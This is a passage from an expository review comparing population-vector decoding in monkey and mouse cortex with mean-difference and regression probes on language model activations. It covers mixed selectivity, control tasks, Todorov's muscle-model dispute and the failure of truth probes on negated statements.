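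Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, say that theory predicts this but that it is false in practice, because some residual-stream coordinates do stand out. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the updates for each coordinate separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024) explains why the choice of algorithm would matter. If an engineer rotates a network's parameters, trains it with plain gradient descent and then reverses the rotation, they get the same network as they would without the rotation, but with Adam they get a different one.

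The axes defined by single units seem to be only slightly special. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of language models on 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model to the unit in the other whose activations correlated best with it, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the matching after rotating the axes at random, which makes each axis a mixture of units. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs, so the difference is probably real, but the rotated axes still reached more than 90% of the original correlation.

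De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched units to brain scans of people reading the sentences, and to linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness. In each case the best possible rotation did considerably better than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical". They also point out that polysemanticity doesn't settle the question, because a unit that responds to many things could still favour some of them more than a random mixture would.

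*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that the axes are essentially random. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed badly on another, but after McCann rotated the activations to match, it worked almost as well as on its own copy. The required rotation looked like one drawn at random, both in its distance from no rotation and in its eigenvalues.

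Those measures can't rule out that two copies have the same 512 axes in a different order. Such a reordering would be about as far from no rotation as a random rotation is, and its eigenvalues would be spread almost as evenly. The method de Varda and colleagues used can detect shared axes in any order, because it matches each unit with whichever one fits it best. Their result is therefore better evidence about whether single units have any significance, and it suggests that they have a little.

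### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neurons in brains often lack clean tuning too. Many neurons in prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, respond to combinations of what an animal sees, remembers and has to do. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that in monkeys comparing quantities, some neurons responded only to number and others to number and the decision together.

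The mixing can be linear or nonlinear. The polysemantic unit A in the earlier example mixed linearly, because it added its responses to French and to cooking. A nonlinear unit might respond only to French recipes. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes the best-known result, from Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013). They analysed prefrontal recordings from monkeys doing a memory task and showed that nonlinear mixing spreads a population's activity over more dimensions, which lets a linear readout make more distinctions.

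Text can be in French or not, and about cooking or not, which gives four kinds of text and 16 ways to label them "yes" or "no". If every unit responds to one feature or adds the two together, the four average activations lie in a plane, and linear probes can produce only 14 of the labellings. They can't produce "French or cooking but not both" or its opposite. Adding a unit that responds only to French text about cooking moves one of the four averages out of the plane, and linear probes can then produce all 16.

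Studies disagree on how common nonlinear mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that recordings have found little purely linear mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in the prefrontal area. Mixing can also arise without learning. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the units in a simulated network with random connections passed the same test for mixed selectivity that the researchers used on real neurons. However, *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that randomly connected models only partly explain the mixing in prefrontal recordings.

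Language models therefore resemble brains in general in having polysemantic units, but they differ from the motor cortex experiments, in which the monkey did one task and the researchers kept the neurons that fitted the tuning equation. If a neuron mixes variables linearly, its preferred direction stays the same and the other variables only shift its baseline. If it mixes them nonlinearly, its preferred direction can change with the task, so votes based on tuning measured in one task could point the wrong way in another. Chung and Abbott think that mixed selectivity, together with the variability of real-world tasks, rules out simple analyses based on tuning, and they recommend studying the geometry of the whole population instead.

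## Decoding comparisons: simple votes against fitted probes

The researchers who built population vectors in motor cortex chose neurons that suited the method. Many neurons in visual cortex don't suit it. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, Montijn, Vinck and Pennartz (2014) compared the simple sum with other decoders.

### Four decoders in mouse visual cortex

Six lightly anaesthetised mice watched striped patterns drift in eight directions, ten times each. Montijn and colleagues recorded 95 to 144 neurons at once in each mouse, using a dye that brightens when a neuron fires. They then tried to recover the direction of the stripes on each of the 80 trials, with four decoders:

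- The population vector works as it does in motor cortex, with brightness in place of firing rate.
- Template matching compares the activity with the average pattern for each direction and picks the most similar.
- Normalised template matching does the same after expressing each neuron's activity in standard deviations from its own mean.
- The Bayesian decoder fits a Gaussian to each neuron's responses to each direction, then picks the direction that makes the observed activity most probable. It treats the neurons as independent.

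The population vector did better than chance but was the least accurate of the four decoders. Template matching was more accurate, the normalised version more accurate still, and the Bayesian decoder the most accurate, with more than 90% of trials correct when it used about 28 or more neurons.

Montijn and colleagues attribute the population vector's errors to two violated assumptions. The method needs preferred directions to be evenly distributed, but visual cortex has a surplus of neurons that prefer horizontal or vertical movement, and a small random sample would be uneven even without that surplus. It also needs each neuron to have a single preferred direction, but most of these neurons respond to movement in both directions along an axis. When the stripes move up, neurons assigned to "up" and neurons assigned to "down" both fire, and their votes cancel. In one trial shown in the paper,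 peaks at 90° and 270° cancelled and left an estimate of 0°. Population vectors work well in visual cortex when they decode the orientation of the stripes, which is the same for both directions of movement, or when researchers use only neurons that prefer one direction.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the population vector. The change in brightness per spike differs between neurons, so the dye alone gave some neurons' votes more weight. Template matching improved greatly with normalisation, which removed this problem, but the researchers did not test a normalised population vector.

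They illustrate the benefit of normalising with two neurons that both respond to a stimulus with 1.0 more than their average activity. One has a standard deviation of 1.0 and the other 0.25, so the response is one standard deviation above average in the first neuron and four in the second. If we treat those standard deviations as independent noise, equal weights give a separation S of 1.94. Dividing each weight by the neuron's variance raises S to 4.12. This correction requires each neuron's variance but no covariances.

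A more serious problem is that Montijn and colleagues scored the decoders on the same 80 trials they had used to fit them. Suppose the neurons had no tuning, only independent Gaussian noise. Each trial would still be one of the ten that determine the average for its own direction, so it would tend to lie slightly closer to that average than to the other seven. A decoder that compares trials with those averages would therefore get about 60% of trials right with 28 neurons and about 90% with 90 neurons. The population vector benefits less because it estimates one preferred direction per neuron instead of eight averages, so part of its deficit could come from the scoring.

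### Why broad tuning helps

Seung and Sompolinsky (1993), in *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes*, compared the population vector with maximum likelihood estimation, the rule the Bayesian decoder above follows. The population vector was much worse for narrowly tuned neurons, but the difference was small for broadly tuned ones.

*Reading out population codes with a matched filter*, by van Rossum, Renart and colleagues, explains that when neurons are narrowly tuned, most are silent for any one stimulus. The population vector still adds them all up, so most contribute only noise.

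If preferred directions are evenly spread and every neuron has equal, independent noise, we can calculate how much precision the population vector loses. To detect a small turn away from a direction θ, the best decoder weights each neuron by the slope of its tuning curve at θ. The population vector weights each neuron by the sine of the angle between θ and its preferred direction. The slope of a cosine is a sine, so for cosine tuning the two sets of weights match and the population vector is as precise as the best decoder. For bell-shaped curves, it needs more neurons to reach the same precision: about 1.25 times as many if the curves fall to half their peak 72° from the preferred direction, and about four times as many if they do so at 34°.

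The simple sum therefore suits motor cortex, but it would work poorly for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are narrowly tuned. One remedy is a matched filter, which weights the responses by the shape of the tuning curve and takes the direction where the filtered response is highest. Van Rossum and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as maximum likelihood when the noise is independent and Gaussian. When all the neurons share noise equally, subtracting their average activity before filtering makes the two methods agree again.

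Zhang and colleagues decoded a rat's position from place cells and found Bayesian methods especially accurate. The smallest errors were within a factor of two of the theoretical limit.

A less accurate decoder can be a better model of the brain. Cuturi and MacNeilage (2013), in *Systematic Biases in Human Heading Estimation*, moved people in a motorised seat and asked which way they had gone. When people moved forwards at an angle, they overestimated how far the direction was from straight ahead, by up to about 6° on average. Neurons that respond to self-motion in one area of monkey cortex disproportionately prefer sideways directions, and a population vector computed from more than 800 of them has a similar bias. A decoder that corrected for this uneven distribution of preferences would not reproduce people's errors. The similarity is weak evidence that the brain computes a population vector,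 since other biased decoders could produce the same pattern.

### Mean differences against regression in language models

The mean-difference probe is the population vector for a single yes-or-no concept, so comparing its accuracy with that of logistic regression shows how much accuracy the simple sum loses in a language model.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an early comparison of mean-difference probes and logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained both to tell true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements were simple, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. On kinds of statement not in the training set, mean-difference probes did worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and about as well in the larger two. With either method, probes trained on number comparisons in the two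 larger models were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

However, Marks and Tegmark used the covariance-corrected weights Σ⁻¹Δ instead of the plain mean difference when they tested on held-out statements of the same kind as the training statements. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy the simple sum loses on data like those it was fitted to.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison on a larger scale. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept they had 144 training passages, half of them with the concept, and about 72 test passages. Some of the test passages were deliberately difficult, because they used a related word in a different sense. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without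 it. Chance is 0.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe | 0.942 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with the training passages | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 |

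The difference between the two probes is not statistically significant, and its direction varies. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean-difference probe scored higher at layer 20 (0.955 against 0.933) and lower at layer 31 (0.921 against 0.942). The low score in the last row depends as much on how well the automatic descriptions match the features as on the features themselves, since using labelled passages to choose the features raised it to 0.917.

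Word counts alone reached 0.914, so these concepts were easy to detect without looking inside a model, which left little room for probes to differ. The training passages were also flawed, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those with the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it. A probe could therefore have learned partly to recognise the writer. However, a probe that recognised only the writer would have failed on the difficult test passages, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

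Two papers from 2026 differ on which probe is better. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the probes read four models' activations on medical questions and answers. At the end of the question, the mean difference averaged an AUROC of 0.724 and logistic regression 0.721. At the first token of the answer, they scored 0.679 and 0.652. The mean difference had its clearest advantage, about 0.07, on text written in the style of notes. *How Context Shapes Truth* tested probes for true statements on a random 20% of its data, and logistic regression was among the most accurate. The mean difference achieved what the paper calls "reasonable accuracy", and a small neural network did worse than logistic regression.

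Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered the broadest set of tasks. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects from front-page headlines to types of cancer, and trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma-2-9B. To build a probe from sparse-autoencoder features, they picked the features whose means differed most between yes and no examples and fitted logistic regression to them. They compared this with five methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

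The sparse-autoencoder probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets, and logistic regression on the original activations was most often the best method. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, unbalanced classes and randomly flipped labels. The sparse-autoencoder features gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions.

None of the five methods was a mean-difference probe, but Kantamneni and colleagues may have included probes close to one in their search. They tuned the penalty on the logistic regression weights over ten orders of magnitude, and a very strong penalty turns those weights towards the mean difference.

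### Few labels and many units

A probe that ignores the covariance can match or beat one that uses it, because the covariance has to be estimated. If the true covariance were known, the weights Σ⁻¹Δ would be at least as good as any others. But inverting an estimate amplifies its errors, so directions that happen to vary little in a small sample get very large weights.

For example, take 100 units with equal, independent Gaussian noise, and suppose that the best possible separation is 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. Correcting for covariance has no benefit here, because there are no correlations to correct for. A standard approximation for large numbers of units gives roughly these scores on new examples:

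| Training examples | Mean difference | Estimated Σ⁻¹Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Errors in the estimated means affect both probes, and the second is also affected by errors in the estimated covariance Σ. With fewer examples than units, the estimated Σ has no inverse. When the noise is strongly correlated, correcting for it can improve accuracy more than the errors in Σ reduce it, so which probe is more accurate depends on the correlations and the number of examples.

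The same limit applies in neuroscience. Montijn and colleagues did not try a decoder that used correlations, because they had only ten trials per direction. For 90 neurons, the covariance matrix for one direction has 4,095 distinct entries.

A ridge penalty reduces the damage, which is one reason the two kinds of probe often have such close scores. The weights can still differ a great deal. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions to separate parts of the same data and measured how well they agreed, in four models and three languages. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.724 for mean differences and 0.182 for logistic regression weights. Mean differences agreed better in all 11 combinations of model and language compared, although in four of them the uncertainty range included no difference. The paper chose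 layers where mean differences agreed well, which tilts the comparison somewhat in their favour.

Two regression probes can therefore detect a concept about equally well with very different weights, which is another reason not to infer much from the weights.

### How accuracy grows with the number of units

With independent noise and an unbiased decoder, going from 10 to 40 neurons halves the typical error, but halving it again takes another 120 neurons. The error curve therefore appears to level off even though it keeps falling toward zero. The 1988 motor cortex simulations used independent noise, so this effect is enough to explain why their curve flattened.

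Scores such as AUROC also flatten because they cannot exceed 1. With Gaussian noise, a separation of S = 2.2 gives an AUROC of 0.94. Doubling the number of equally informative units with independent noise would double S² and raise the AUROC to 0.986. Doubling the number again would double S² again but raise the AUROC only to 0.999. A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that additional units are redundant.

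In the mouse recordings, the Bayesian decoder improved quickly as Montijn and colleagues added neurons, while the population vector improved so slowly that it would have needed a very large sample to catch up. They also measured how much each neuron contributed to decoding in groups of 2 to 15. In the smallest groups, a neuron's selectivity hardly mattered. In larger groups, selective neurons contributed more, because other neurons covered the directions to which they did not respond. Neurons whose tuning differed from the rest of the group also contributed more.

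For language models, the nearest equivalent is the number of sparse-autoencoder features a probe uses. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with more features did better on average, and used 128 when performance mattered most. A single feature was enough for some concepts. For example, one identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, whereas no single neuron in motor cortex can identify the direction of a reach.

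But each learned feature reads from every unit in the layer, so to produce a curve comparable to the one from 1988, a researcher would have to refit a probe on random subsets of the units themselves. In the residual stream, the choice of units should matter little, because its axes are only slightly special.

### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A linear probe on a large layer has thousands of weights, so it might learn the labels from details that have little to do with the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task has 45 possible tags. They constructed a control task with the same tags:

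1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with common tags more likely. "Dog" might get the tag for a verb.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. They call the difference selectivity.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Some results, in per cent:

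| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 intermediate sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Its high score on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, which it could do because ELMo's activations identify the word and a few common words make up much of any text.

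Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and a suitable penalty on the weights did. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity when probes predicted parts of speech.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

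One argument for keeping complex probes is that some properties may be encoded nonlinearly, and a linear probe would miss them. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and a simpler probe 89.0%. But the network's selectivity was −0.7, so it did slightly better on random rules than on real grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, accepts that the gain in accuracy may justify complex probes if researchers use proper controls. Also, a high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the words, but not that it did so on the real task.

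Another test is how probes handle mistakes in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. They trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the vote. Overall, the probes were about equally accurate. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single sparse-autoencoder feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 features and then logistic regression on all the activations. This fits the idea that a probe with more fitted parameters also learns the labellers' errors.

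The population vector has much less freedom because each neuron is fitted separately, with only four coefficients. Suppose we shuffled the labels of the eight reach targets at random as a control task. Most cosine-tuned neurons would fit the new labels badly, and the population vector would usually point the wrong way. But a regression on hundreds of neurons could combine their small departures from cosine tuning to match almost any eight labels.

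Even with few coefficients per neuron, a population vector can look accurate by chance if researchers test it on the data they used to fit it. Suppose 475 neurons have average rates that differ across the eight targets only by chance. Each neuron's fitted preferred direction leans towards the targets that had the highest rates, so its votes for those targets tend to point the right way. The sum of all 475 votes would point within about 5° of each target, even though the neurons carry no information about direction. The 1988 study avoided this by excluding neurons without reliable tuning.

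## Dissociation experiments: when the decoded variable is not the one represented

A decoder can pass every test for chance and memorisation even when the neurons represent a different variable from the one it decodes. When a monkey reaches to the right, its hand moves right, but its shoulder and elbow also turn in a particular way, certain muscles contract, and the hand accelerates to the right before slowing down. A decoder fitted to ordinary reaches could be using any of these variables. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs movements that change how the variables relate to each other, such as the same reach with a load in the hand or with the forearm turned over.

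### A muscle model that gives accurate population vectors

By 2000, experimenters had found that the firing of motor cortex neurons correlated with many quantities besides movement direction, including the hand's acceleration and its distance from the target. That year Emanuel Todorov argued that many of these correlations would arise if the neurons simply activated muscles.

At the same level of activation, a muscle pulls less hard when it is short or shortening. To move the hand as planned, motor cortex has to send extra activation to make up for the lost force. The amount depends on the hand's position and velocity, so a neuron that only drives muscles will seem to encode both.

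Todorov assumed that each neuron pulls the hand in its preferred direction and that these directions are evenly spread. Apart from a correction for the geometry of the arm, the population vector is then

P = f + 1·a + 10·v + 50·x

Here f is the force the hand exerts on outside objects, and a, v and x are the hand's acceleration, velocity and displacement from the centre of the workspace. The numbers are rough values for a human arm, with a mass of 1 kg, damping of 10 newtons per metre per second, and stiffness of 50 newtons per metre. The neurons fire about 100 milliseconds before the movement the equation describes.

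In a smooth 10 cm reach from the centre that lasts half a second, the velocity term peaks at about 3.8 newtons and the acceleration term at 2.3. When the hand brakes hardest, acceleration contributes −2.3 newtons, but velocity adds 1.7 and displacement 4.7, so P still points forwards. The population vector points along the movement throughout the reach, although no neuron in the model encodes direction as such.

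If the monkey makes the same reach in half the time, velocity doubles and acceleration quadruples, so at the hardest braking the terms add up to about −1.2 newtons. P then points backwards while the hand is still moving forwards. A heavy object in the hand has the same effect. Todorov cited experiments in which monkeys moved while holding a pendulum, and the population vector reversed more often with heavier pendulums. The vector would never reverse in this way if it coded only velocity, and it would reverse in every reach if it coded only force.

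### The replies

Moran and Schwartz objected to Todorov's explanation of one of their results. In *Motor cortical activity during drawing movements*, monkeys traced spirals, and the population vector pointed in each direction shortly before the finger moved that way. The interval was longer where the path curved more tightly. One interpretation was that motor cortex does more to control curved movements than straight ones.

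In Todorov's equation, the time by which P leads the finger varies even though the delay from neurons to muscles is fixed. On a circle around the centre of the workspace, velocity points along the path, acceleration points inwards and displacement points outwards. In a tight, quick turn, acceleration outweighs displacement and tilts P towards the direction the finger will move next, whereas in a wide turn displacement outweighs acceleration and tilts P the other way. With Todorov's values, P leads the finger by about 140 milliseconds on a circle of radius 1.5 cm and by about 50 milliseconds on one of radius 3 cm.

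Moran and Schwartz replied that this effect comes entirely from the stiffness term. Without that term, the interval would shrink slightly as the curve tightened. They also considered the term unrealistic, because a real muscle is springy only when it is active, whereas in Todorov's model inactive muscles would hold the hand up at chest level. Todorov answered that active muscles do have stiffness, so there was no reason to set it to zero. He repeated the calculation with a detailed muscle model in which stiffness depends on activation, and the interval varied with curvature in much the same way. This answers the objection about muscles, but it shows only that a muscle code could have produced the spiral data.

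The exchange with Georgopoulos and James Ashe was about how to label neurons. Ashe and Georgopoulos had tried to predict the firing of 290 neurons from four variables, one at a time, and labelled each neuron with the variable that predicted it best. Before the analysis they smoothed the firing rates and took square roots, a common way to make spike counts less skewed. Todorov applied the procedure to simulated neurons whose firing depended only on position, velocity and acceleration:

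| Label | Real neurons, square root | Real neurons, no square root | Simulated, smoothed and square root | Simulated, neither | Simulated, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 47% | 43% | 43% | 26% | 0% |
| Velocity | 40% | 40% | 39% | 56% | 49% |
| Position | 7% | 9% | 16% | 16% | 46% |
| Acceleration | 7% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Georgopoulos and Ashe reanalysed their recordings without the square-root transformation to show that it had not produced their result, and the percentages barely changed. Todorov replied that two analyses of the same real neurons can share a bias, which nobody can measure without knowing the correct labels. In the simulation, where the correct labels are known, the procedure found many directional neurons with or without the transformation.

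The mistake happens because the target's direction stays constant during a reach, while position, velocity and acceleration rise and fall at different times. The activity of a neuron that mixes all three can match the constant direction better than it matches any one of them. This is strong evidence against the labelling procedure, but it doesn't show how many of the 290 real neurons encode direction. Even an unbiased procedure would give labels that depend on the task. A neuron labelled "velocity" in slow reaches could be labelled "acceleration" in fast ones without any change in how it works.

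### Reaches in a horizontal plane

In 2001 Stephen Scott and colleagues tested the population vector in a task that let them measure the arm's mechanics. Monkeys reached with the right arm in a horizontal plane while the researchers recorded 214 neurons in motor cortex. Reaching in some directions demands much more of the shoulder and elbow than reaching in others.

The population vector had systematic errors. It differed significantly from the hand's direction in all five directions for which the researchers had measured every neuron's firing rate. They used these five because, for most neurons, they had to estimate the rates for some of the other 11 directions from a fitted tuning curve.

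They traced the errors to an uneven distribution of preferred directions. More neurons preferred the directions that required high peak power at the joints (turning force multiplied by speed of rotation). The strength of tuning did not vary systematically with direction, so it did not explain the errors. The monkeys still reached their targets, so accurate reaching does not require a population vector that points along the movement.

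An optimal linear estimator could have corrected for the crowding and given better estimates of direction. That would help someone controlling a cursor, but it would have hidden the mismatch that led Scott and colleagues to joint power. A fitted probe has the same drawback. It adjusts its weights to whatever the activations contain, so its accuracy does little to reveal that the units are organised around another variable.

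The result also conflicts with the simplifying assumption in Todorov's model that the effects of the arm's geometry cancel exactly when the hand carries no load, leaving the population vector accurate. In the horizontal plane, these effects evidently did not cancel.

### The same movement in another posture

Changing the arm's posture separates direction in space from muscle activity without adding a load. A monkey moves its hand upwards by extending the wrist when its palm is down and by flexing the wrist when its palm is up. In *Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex*, Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999) used a monkey with more than eight years of training on a wrist task. It moved a cursor in eight directions with its forearm in three positions, from palm down to palm up.

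When the forearm turns through 180°, a neuron that encodes direction in space should keep the same preferred direction, while the preferred direction of a neuron that encodes wrist joint angle should also turn by 180°. The preferred directions of the seven muscles active in the task shifted by an intermediate amount, between 46° and 90°, with an average of 71°.

Of 88 neurons with directional tuning in all three postures, 28 had preferred directions that shifted by an average of 70°, much as those of the muscles did. Another 44 shifted by only 12° on average and so followed direction in space. The remaining 16 shifted inconsistently. Kakei and colleagues concluded that motor cortex represents both muscles and movements. They found the two groups at similar places and depths, and could not determine which sends commands to the spinal cord.

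A population vector that pooled these neurons would give the wrong direction in a new posture. Suppose someone measures the preferred directions with the palm down and then decodes movements with the palm up. If the preferred directions are evenly distributed and tuning strengths are equal, the vector sum of the 28 muscle-like neurons is off by about 70°, that of the other 44 by about 12°, and the total by about 34°. Tests in the original posture would not reveal this error.

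Even the 44 neurons that followed direction in space might be driving muscles. Todorov showed that a muscle's preferred direction can turn while the preferred directions of its input neurons stay fixed. For example, if a muscle receives equal input from a neuron that prefers 0° and another that prefers 90°, the muscle prefers 45°. If the first neuron's response doubles in a new posture, the muscle prefers 27°. The strength of the response changed markedly with posture in 27 of the 44 neurons, so this explanation fits them better than it fits the other 17.

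Moran and Schwartz found further evidence against a simple match between neurons and muscles. In *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching*, they recorded arm muscles as well as neurons and reported that both had preferred directions, but that the distributions of these directions differed significantly.

### Motor cortex as a dynamical system

The researchers in these disputes were all looking for the quantity that a neuron's firing represents. A later group questioned whether most neurons in motor cortex represent any such quantity. On their view, the firing reflects the workings of a circuit that generates movement. The tuning equation predicts firing rates from the movement, but a dynamical system follows

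dr/dt = g(r)

apart from outside input. The change in the population's activity at each moment depends on its present activity, just as the next position of a pendulum depends on its present position and speed. Preparation sets the starting point, and the circuit then produces a pattern of activity that drives the muscles.

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, looked for rotations in the neural activity of four monkeys, using 469 neurons recorded one at a time and another 364 recordings from implanted arrays. In a plane of activity space that captured 28% of the variance on average, the activity rotated for about one cycle during each reach, in the same direction whether the hand's path was straight, clockwise or anticlockwise. Neither simulated neurons tuned to velocity and speed nor recordings from muscles showed consistent rotations.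 But the sum of two brief oscillations with fixed frequencies reproduced a shoulder muscle's activity with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so rotations could be useful for building muscle commands.

Churchland and Cunningham (2014), in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, report that preferred directions are unstable, in that the reach that evoked a neuron's largest response typically changed during a trial. They still summarise the population with weighted sums of neurons' responses, but choose the weights to reveal rotations in the population's activity.

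Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, found a flaw in the comparison with velocity tuning. Real neurons lead the movement by different amounts of time, and simulated cosine-tuned neurons produced rotations when given similar variation in timing. The researchers then devised a stricter test, which shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron while approximately preserving the correlations between neurons. Rotations in the tuned simulation remained after the shuffling, so they did not depend on how the neurons' responses to the same reach related to one another, whereas rotations in the motor cortex data and in a simulated dynamical system did. The test generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than eight kinds of reach, so it would have been of little use with the classic eight targets.

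They also trained an artificial network of 200 units to produce reaches in 13 directions. The units' preferred directions changed rapidly once the movement began, yet a population vector computed from the units predicted the reaches well. Cosine tuning for velocity explained an average of 63% of the variance in a unit's activity, similar to published results from monkeys. It is unsurprising that velocity was decodable, because the network had to output it as a weighted sum of its units. More importantly, neither an accurate population vector nor a good tuning fit required stable preferred directions.

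Correlated variables also complicate the dynamical view. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in a part of somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, and in the arm movements themselves, so rotations alone do not show that motor cortex generates the pattern internally. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) did not find rotational dynamics when monkeys grasped objects (*Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*).

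In the review *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, Kalaska (2019) says researchers have not agreed on what motor cortex encodes partly because the laws of motion tie many movement variables together. Kalaska adds that the newer work confirms the older single-neuron measurements and changes only their interpretation. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2026) says that the mechanism is still debated and that the evidence for motor cortex literally representing movement parameters is inconclusive.

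### Truth and what usually goes with it

Dissociation experiments are easier to run on language models than on monkeys, which take years to train. A researcher can write texts in which the intended concept varies independently of the properties that usually accompany it. Truth is a good example of a concept to test this way, because true sentences also tend to be plausible and similar to text the model has seen before.

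In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested earlier truth probes on negated sentences. Probes trained on statements without "not" failed when "not" was added to the same statements. The probes had evidently learned a feature that is correlated with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines this failure layer by layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

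A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same pattern:

| Statement | City and country match | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Italy | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Italy | no | yes | yes |

Truth and matching have opposite values in the last two rows but the same value in the first two, so no amount of data like the first two rows can separate them. Over all four rows, a statement is true when exactly one of the other two columns contains "yes". This is the same labelling as "French or cooking but not both", which a linear probe cannot produce from units that only add the two features. If a linear probe succeeds on all four rows, the network must already have combined matching and negation nonlinearly. Success in the middle layers is therefore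 better evidence than a perfect score on plain statements.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the outcome also depends on the model. It trained probes on simple statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones:

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
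| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the 13B chat model onwards, the choice of probe made little difference. The early failures therefore do not show that linear probes generally confuse truth with matching. Weaker models may lack a consistent representation of truth for a probe to detect.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) examined changes of task rather than negation. It trained a probe for each of several tasks and tested each probe on the other tasks. The probes generally failed to transfer, except between tasks whose probes pointed in similar directions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper describes as near-orthogonal and takes as evidence against a universal truth direction.

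The failed transfers are better evidence for that conclusion than the angles are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, much closer than random directions in a large network usually are. Logistic regression weights can also differ a lot between samples of the same data, so we should expect some low cosines between tasks even if the tasks share a representation of truth.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth representations degraded after superficial changes in presentation, across probing methods, model families and datasets. It concludes that models rely on a statement's resemblance to their training data to judge whether it is true. But a probe's score can drop either because the information has disappeared from the activations or because it is still there along a direction that the old probe does not read. Fitting a new probe to the reworded statements helps to distinguish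 these cases, much as an experimenter could measure preferred directions again after turning the forearm.

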